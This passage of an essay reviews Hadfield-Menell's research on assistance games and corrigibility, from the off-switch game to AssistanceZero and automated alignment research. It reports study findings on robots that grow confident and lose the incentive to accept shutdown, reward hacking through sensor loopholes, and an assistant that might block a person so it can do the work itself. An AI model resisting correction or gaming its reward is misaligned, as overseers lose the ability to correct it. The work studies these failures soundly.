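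The paper shows that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty about U matches the evidence. Too little uncertainty makes the robot hard to correct, and too much makes it ineffective, increasingly so as the number of actions it can choose from grows. Hadfield-Menell's example of excessive deference is Clippy, Microsoft's paperclip assistant from the 1990s, which constantly offered help and always went away when users said no. He told the Future of Life Institute that systems can be "too corrigible for the market", and that we should expect companies to respond to this.

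### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The fall in the limit from 0.4 to 0.05 is a problem for any robot that learns. In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell said that a system that is initially open to oversight should be expected to lose its incentive to accept it as it grows more confident. Filan extended the point on AXRP, saying that once the robot has learned everything it can from human behaviour, the off switch gives it no new information and it is back in the situation Soares described.

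Hadfield-Menell replied that if people's preferences drift, the robot always has more to learn. If the robot has set up its inference correctly and has eliminated its uncertainty, he said, then arguably nobody needs an off switch. He also admitted that it was quite unclear what these models assume about agents, and said that building systems to become fully rational in the limit is probably a mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* adds that a robot that knows the human's preferences perfectly may still not know some fact about the world that would make its plan a disaster.

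The reply about eliminating uncertainty is correct within the model, but only if the robot is "set up correctly". A robot that is certain behaves the same way whether it is right or wrong. Filan said he would be less nervous about a robot that did what he wanted even when it thought this was a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell answered with a paper he and Smitha Milli had written about whether a robot should obey in such cases.

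### Missing features and obedience

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the off-switch game to many rounds. In each round, a simulated person orders one of ten actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's measurable properties. The person knows the weights but sometimes gives a bad order, and the robot infers the weights from her orders.

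With the right model, the best robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person giving them. If she makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more from its independence, but it learns more slowly because her orders are worse evidence.

If the robot's model lacks some of the features the human cares about, however, the robot obeys less than it should and can leave her worse off than blind obedience would. Extra, irrelevant features do much less harm. The robot obeys more than it needs to for a while, then learns that those features don't matter and still achieves the maximum possible gain.

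Missing features can make a robot confidently wrong. Suppose a robot judges cups of coffee only by size, and its owner always orders a medium because nothing else fits the cup holder in her car. The robot would expect her to order a large if she liked bigger cups and a small if she liked smaller ones, so it can only conclude that she made a mistake or doesn't care about size. With β, the reliability parameter from the coffee-and-tea example, set to 1, ten medium orders favour "she doesn't care about size" over "each step up in size is worth 2 to her" by about 34,000 to 1. The robot becomes almost certain that any cup will do. More medium orders only strengthen this mistake, because the robot's hypotheses don't include the cup holder.

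Milli and colleagues propose that a robot begin with a period of pure obedience to check whether its model is missing something. A robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights that best fit the orders so far, will obey a person's first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best choice. The robot can therefore test whether its model could explain each order taken alone. If the model often can't, it is probably missing something, and the robot should stay obedient. In simulations with a ten-order trial period, this robot did better than the original when features were missing and equally well when they weren't. The maximum-likelihood estimate is also unaffected by a wrong guess about how error-prone the person is, unlike the theoretically optimal policy.

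The check won't catch every missing feature, since the robot may find a wrong explanation that fits. Filan asked whether a robot could tell an irrational human from one who knows something the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell said that it sometimes can't, for the same reason that nobody can tell from Shah's choice of an apple whether he likes apples.

The risk that designers leave out features that matter is a better argument for an off switch than the one in the original off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute that wanting to be able to turn a system off comes more from a belief that we will almost never manage to explain everything we care about than from a view about optimal robot behaviour. How much a robot should defer then depends on how complete its designers think their list of features is. He thought a self-driving car might justifiably rely on its own judgment,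 because its designers roughly know what matters and a passenger who suddenly has to take over may drive badly. For less well-understood tasks, he favoured a long initial period in which the robot simply obeys.

### Treating a reward function as evidence

Most designers write a reward function, test it and release the system. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is about what a robot should conclude from a reward function that it doesn't take literally. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues treat the function the designer writes, which they call the "proxy", as evidence about what she wants. They assume she chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environments where she tested it.

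The true reward is again a weighted sum of features, with weights w. The robot's belief about w after seeing the proxy is

P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w).

Here φ is the average feature totals of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training environment, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if w were the true reward weights. β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. Calculating Z(w) exactly is impractical because each possible proxy requires solving a planning problem. In one of the paper's approximations, the robot works out how the proxy would make it behave in the training environment, then learns from that behaviour as if it had watched an expert demonstrate it β times.

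A designer's robot has to cross a park, and she can give it one of two proxies. One penalises grass, so the robot walks six steps on dirt. The other ignores grass, so the robot takes a four-step shortcut that includes two cells of grass. Each step costs 1, and the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass costs the designer an extra 3 per cell and a 50% probability that it costs her nothing extra. With β = 1, a designer who minds the grass would write the grass-penalising proxy 98% of the time, and one who doesn't would write it 12% of the time. If the robot receives that proxy, its probability that she minds rises to 89%.

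The park has no lava, so both proxies would have produced the same paths whatever lava is worth to her. The proxy therefore carries no information about lava. If the company then sends the robot to Hawaii, the robot has a principled reason to ignore the value its reward function assigns to lava.

This alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot assigns equal probability to lava being worth +10 or −10, the average is 0, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive through if that is the shortest route. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore used risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples many reward functions that fit the proxy and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward.

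Hadfield-Menell recalled on AXRP that his first attempt at this "totally failed", and that he took a long time to find out why. Adding 100 to every reward in a function doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so the inference can't determine such constants, but they do affect which of the sampled functions looks worst. The solution is to choose a reference point to which every function assigns the same value. This choice also determines what the robot does when it is very unsure. It tends to stay put if the reference is its starting position, and tries to reproduce what it did in training if the reference is the average feature totals from training. The training reference worked best in these experiments, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The designer has to choose this fallback because the robot can't infer it.

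The experiments used grid maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass for training, and added 5% lava for testing. Robots that treated the proxy as evidence entered the lava much less often than robots that took it literally. The method also reduced reward hacking, where a robot exploits a loophole in its reward. In that test, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but lava later registered as grass on one and as the target on the other. The robot using the method headed for the real target, where the two readings matched.

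In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when the designer fitted her proxy directly to those numbers. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target.

The method can handle a designer who forgets lava only if the robot's representation contains something that sets lava apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably none of the reward functions it considered would come close to the true one. They add that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward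 Design* (2023) develop this idea.

### Why a fixed proxy eventually fails

A proxy that leaves something out can do harm even in a familiar environment, without a surprise like lava, if the system optimises it hard enough. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use the example of a recommender system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention and screen space keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, since well-being is very hard to measure.

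Suppose the scores can't fall below zero and the system takes equally from the two attributes it ignores. With some made-up starting values:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well at first, which is part of the danger. The final loss is modest here only because the ignored attributes stop falling at zero.

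The main theorem assumes that people want more of every attribute, that resources are limited, that the proxy covers only some of the attributes, and that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If an ignored attribute can fall low enough, then fully optimising any fixed proxy that rewards more of the attributes it covers will push utility below any chosen level, whichever optimisation algorithm is used.

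The condition about changing the world usually reflects diminishing returns. Each extra unit of revenue is worth less, or requires giving up more of something else, until the trade does harm. If gaining one unit of revenue always meant losing one equally valuable unit of well-being, the system could trade forever without making anyone worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that without this condition there is always some incomplete proxy for which disaster isn't guaranteed. The theorem doesn't specify how long the damage takes, and a system that stops optimising early may never cause it.

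One remedy is to stop the system from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Every gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but in the example no gain is possible, because revenue and engagement quality can't rise together without taking resources from the other two attributes. The system also has to protect attributes that nobody has listed for it.

Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At each step, the designers include the attributes where an extra unit of resources would currently do the most good, then revise the list or switch the system off before it goes too far. Hadfield-Menell explained to Imbue that such a proxy gives a local direction for improvement and needn't define what people want in the long run. This is guaranteed to work only if the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. If it can destroy a lot of well-being for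 a tiny gain in revenue, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately.

Combining the remedies leads to the best possible outcome. The designers let the system trade off only the two attributes where resources currently do the most and the least good, and hold the rest fixed. In the example, it first moves revenue and diversity to 5 each, then does the same with engagement quality and well-being, for a total of 20. But people have to know the relative value of every attribute at each step, including those that are hard to measure. They also need a system that lets them change its objective, which is the problem the off-switch game began with.

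### Persuading the sceptics

Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that Russell kept meeting the off-switch objection in his talks, and that a point about incentives that seemed clear to both of them "was not being recognized". The paper was partly meant to make that point unmistakable. He thought very simple models were good for this because you can explain them to non-technical friends.

When Filan asked whether the argument had worked, Hadfield-Menell answered "Not really". He attributed this to the sceptics having moved on, not to the argument itself. By 2021 many other critics were attacking AI for the problems it was already causing, and people who wanted to protect research funding had turned to answering those critics instead.

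For the other side of the debate, he recommended a long blog post by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that was, in effect, a response to *The Off-Switch Game*. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) had praised an earlier Brooks post, "Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat", for dispelling myths about current AI, but complained that it barely addressed the ideas of people like Russell. Brooks's later response is some evidence against Hadfield-Menell's explanation, since it shows that a prominent sceptic hadn't simply moved on. The game also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, so it gives little reason to worry to anyone who doubts that future machines will work that way.

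## What the framing gained in academia, and where it falls short (2018–2026)

Hadfield-Menell built an academic career around his models, though they converted few sceptics. He joined MIT in 2021. MIT EECS's *Five in EECS Appointed to Career Development Professorships*, which announced his first named chair, describes his aim as developing "frameworks that account for uncertainty about the objective", the central idea of the 2016 paper. The same phrase appears in MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* (2025), which reports his promotion to associate professor without tenure. He has taught a seminar on AI alignment at MIT.

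Research funders also supported the work. The US National Science Foundation supported Hadfield-Menell's doctorate. In 2022 he won an AI2050 fellowship from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences for a project on missing features. He proposed systems that widen or narrow the set of rewards they consider possible, depending on how much influence they have over the world. The July 2026 paper *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* received funding from the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research, Google, the European Research Council and Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder concerned with AI risk.

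MIT's notices don't give reasons for the appointments, though. A successful career is also weak evidence that a strategy works, because people who tried it and left academia don't appear in promotion notices.

### How much credit the framing deserves

Alignment also entered universities by other routes. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought concern about it to a wide audience in 2014, and the Future of Life Institute's grants funded work on it in 2015. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) translated the concern into a list of practical machine learning problems. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, misbehaving language models became an everyday commercial problem. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), which Hadfield-Menell himself co-wrote, cites *Concrete Problems* for the need to align AI and the 2016 CIRL paper for a way to model it.

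That division seems about right. The framing gave researchers a problem they can state in half a page and extend by changing one assumption. It probably did not create most of the demand for alignment research, which was already growing before the paper came out.

Other researchers built on the problem, but slowly. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ask why assistance games "remain a poorly studied method for training AI assistants", and note that earlier experiments used fewer than 20 possible goals. Meanwhile, companies trained their assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Much of the new work on assistance games still comes from Berkeley, where everyone who wrote *AssistanceZero* or the July 2026 paper works, including Russell. But the 2026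 paper's co-authors include Michael Jordan and Nika Haghtalab, who work mainly on machine learning theory, so the problem can attract people from outside the original circle.

### Contracts, recommendations and groups

The framing also gave Hadfield-Menell a way into other subjects. Economists study "incomplete contracts", which can't say what should happen in every possible event. His example on AXRP was the pandemic, which many contracts covered only through vague clauses about acts of God. He thinks of a reward function as a contract between a designer and a system, with the same gaps. *What Are You Optimizing For?*, which he co-wrote, documents how companies had tried to make recommender systems serve neglected goals. The paper doesn't use CIRL directly, but he thought assistance games were valuable here because they gave researchers a category for such fixes, turning them from "features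 of practice to objects of study".

When Filan asked how his work could do harm, Hadfield-Menell answered that value alignment is "as dual use as a technology could be". A method that makes AI do what its owner wants gives that owner more power. He worried that Facebook would get good at aligning systems with itself while nobody aligned Facebook with the public, and said it might be fundamentally immoral for one individual to have undue influence over the future. He tentatively suggested that people might want methods that can align a system only with a group.

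Groups are harder to learn from because their members have reasons to mislead. Suppose two housemates show a robot what temperature they like, and it sets the average. One wants 18°C and the other 22°C. If the second housemate sets the dial to 26°C during her demonstration, the average is 22°C, which is what she wants. Fickinger and colleagues apply a classic result from voting theory to this problem. When demonstrations matter little compared with what the robot does afterwards, any deterministic rule that gives each person a best strategy regardless of what the others do must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. Letting one person decide is the concentration of power that Hadfield-Menell feared.

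Demonstrations that take effort or cause discomfort reduce the problem. If the housemate has to sit in a 26°C room for a week to make her point, she has less reason to exaggerate.

### AssistanceZero: a game with 10^400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could solve an assistance game of realistic size. Their game uses a version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building it, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. The space measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, allowing more than 10^400 possible goals. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each mistake.

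Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. It failed because an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so it first learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little. But they point out that this could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

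AssistanceZero predicts the person's goal separately from choosing how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That search requires the outcome and value of each move, which in the building game depend on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and the search uses those predictions to plan the assistant's moves.

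The assistant also needs a simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an experienced player helping in half of the sessions. Simulated people who only maximised reward matched the real ones poorly. After five minutes, one of them had finished 96% of a house, while real people had finished 42%. This counts against models that treat people as nearly rational. The best training partner combined imitation of the recorded players with some planning.

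The table compares the resulting assistant with one that first learned to predict a builder's actions and then learned to copy the human helper. The first two columns of numbers come from simulated builders and the last from real players. Each player built the same house with every kind of partner and once alone.

| Partner | Builder's actions per house | Share of house the partner built | Helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
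|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Imitation-trained assistant | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Expert human | – | – | 4.0 |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it would break the others.

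This is good evidence that large assistance games can be solved, but weaker evidence that they work better than current ways of training assistants. The imitation-trained assistant had only about nine sessions of expert help to copy, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with full RLHF because it was hard to apply to this game. The experiment also does not test the problem of missing features. Every house a player could want is an arrangement of the ten block types, so the assistant can always represent the correct goal.

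### What two learners can guarantee

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies how well a person and an assistant can do if they start without a common language. In each round, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The paper compares their total reward with that of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight.

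Finding that pair by brute force is impractical, because even with 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. The paper's algorithms run in polynomial time and guarantee at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best total, minus a loss from learning. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes roughly 16 times as many rounds.

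A made-up example shows where the 63% comes from. Suppose the person has a few buttons, and the assistant has to decide which tray of food each button will bring. Each tray suits some of her moods. The two of them do best if as many moods as possible have a button that works. An algorithm can make this easier by first letting each button bring a mixture of trays, then drawing one tray per button at random. Say each of k buttons has a 1/k chance of bringing something that suits a given mood. The easier problem counts that mood as fully served, but after the draw the chance that at least one button works is

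1 − (1 − 1/k)^k.

This is 75% for two buttons and falls towards 1 − 1/e as the number of buttons grows.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general. The button problem is a version of "maximum coverage", in which you pick a fixed number of sets to cover as many items as possible. Uriel Feige showed in the 1990s that beating 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible coverage is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Two learners that reliably beat 63% of the best total in the assistance game could be used to beat that share in maximum coverage. Since the learners may make random choices, RP would then equal NP, meaning that fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, which few computer scientists believe. The limit concerns the worst case, and many actual games may be much easier.

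To coordinate, the person computes a good pair of policies from her past preferences and follows her own, which she rarely changes. For each of her actions, the assistant separately records which responses have worked well recently, so it can adapt when she changes policy. Learning is faster if the two agree beforehand on a code that lets her spell out a new policy through a string of actions. Halving the loss then takes about 4 times as many rounds, instead of 16 times as many. But Hadfield-Menell considers this kind of rich code brittle.

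The biggest departure from the 2016 model is that the assistant sees the reward after every round. The theorem therefore applies best where someone can score each interaction accurately.

### Goals that change in conversation

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), Hadfield-Menell's own recent extension, deals with goals that nobody can list in advance. It replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals in ordinary language that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12 and then add "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies, which is simple but gives a dairy allergy no more weight than a favourite brand of sugar.

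Because exact solutions are out of reach, the researchers use a language model to propose sets of goals, drop the unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. The assistant acts on the sets that win most often, or asks more questions. They don't claim this is optimal. The later version of the paper, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, says that assistance games "have not yet been applied to modern LLM agents", which helps explain why they wanted to try.

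They tested the method on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and coding. In each domain, at least one version matched or beat assistants that worked from the conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring, but human raters ranked the methods similarly on a smaller sample.

In a separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing candidate goals in pairs found the correct answer every time it was among the candidates, while simpler prompts found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the pairwise method was right only a third of the time, no better than a model that just answered the question. Missing features therefore remain a problem even when goals are written in plain English, because the method is much better at choosing among goals than at generating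 the right one.

### What the MIT group works on now

Assistance games are a small part of what Hadfield-Menell's group does. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's publication list has eight papers for 2025 and none yet for 2026. Only *Open-Universe Assistance Games* is about the framework. The others cover:

- evaluation, including attacks that tamper with a model to reveal hidden abilities, and the unreliability of tests for cultural alignment
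- the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
- policy, including deepfake abuse, the use of evidence in AI regulation and an index of AI agents
- training models on people's preferences without losing diversity.

Of the 31 papers listed since 2022, only two clearly continue the work on assistance games, and the first is an earlier version of the second. Many of the papers from the earlier years are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Hadfield-Menell now describes the group's research as interpreting and evaluating the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback, and designing the social and multi-agent structures needed to oversee AI. He doesn't mention assistance games in that description or give a reason for the mix of topics. His students can evidently work on alignment at MIT without working on his best-known model.

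### Does academia reward the right problems?

Russell has higher hopes for assistance games than Hadfield-Menell does. Laidlaw and colleagues cite Russell's 2019 argument that the games could form the core of a solution to controlling superintelligent AI. Hadfield-Menell thinks that building today's systems as assistance games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. If he is right, a researcher could spend years improving solutions to these games without making a dangerous system any safer.

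This is a case of a wider objection that universities reward what people can formalise over what matters most. Hadfield-Menell's own theorem about incomplete proxies suggests a reason to worry, because publications are a proxy for useful research, and reviewers can check a proof more easily than they can judge whether its assumptions leave out the main danger.

The recent papers give the objection some support. AssistanceZero works when the assistant can represent every possible goal, and the 2026 guarantees hold when the assistant can see the reward. Ma and colleagues studied goals that nobody has listed, which is closer to the original worry, and their results are the least conclusive.

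The best defence of the framing is that a simple model can expose a failure before anyone knows how to fix it. Ma and colleagues argue that assistance games predict that language-model agents will often decide too early what a user wants and then fail to recover. In these games, the fault comes from a lack of uncertainty about the user's goal. This explanation came after the fault was observed, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been, but it does suggest an experiment.

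The framing also changes what practitioners look for. Hadfield-Menell wants engineers to ask whether they have given a system enough information about what people value, which they can do without solving a formal game. He cited the researcher Alex Hanna's observation that a language model can have trillions of parameters, while only hundreds of decisions go into choosing its data. He admitted that the comparison is complicated, since the text itself is full of human values.

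### Choosing a problem for a PhD

A precise model is attractive partly because students can test hunches on it. Filan had noticed that a diagram of the off-switch game looks like one from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, and asked whether the resemblance meant anything. Hadfield-Menell said he would warn a PhD student who brought him the idea that it was about 70% likely to be a red herring, but he would still be interested in looking into it. He was most excited about a different extension, in which the person also decides how hard to think about what she wants. Thinking takes effort, so the robot might have to persuade her that a question is worth thinking about.

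The case for working on precisely stated problems has changed since he gave that interview. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten failures that researchers can already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. For comparison, 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The researchers covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't help them.

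The contest favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Chen and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to open-ended research, where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right. When a failure has no benchmark, agents can't measure whether their methods are improving.

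One can infer from these results, though Chen and colleagues did not test it, that a student now gains less from being good at solving problems that already have a clear score. Turning a vague worry into a problem with a clear score should be worth more, because agents can then work on it cheaply. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors did the first half of this in 2016, when they defined a worry about badly stated goals in a way others could use. But a badly chosen score would also do more harm now, because agents would optimise it before people noticed what it left out.

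This gives students a reason to start with behaviour nobody has measured. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the best deep learning engineers are good at spotting something a system does that its objective doesn't capture, finding a way to measure it, and feeding the measurement back into the system. Agents can already do much of the feedback step. Chen and colleagues propose automating part of the measurement step too, with a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test.
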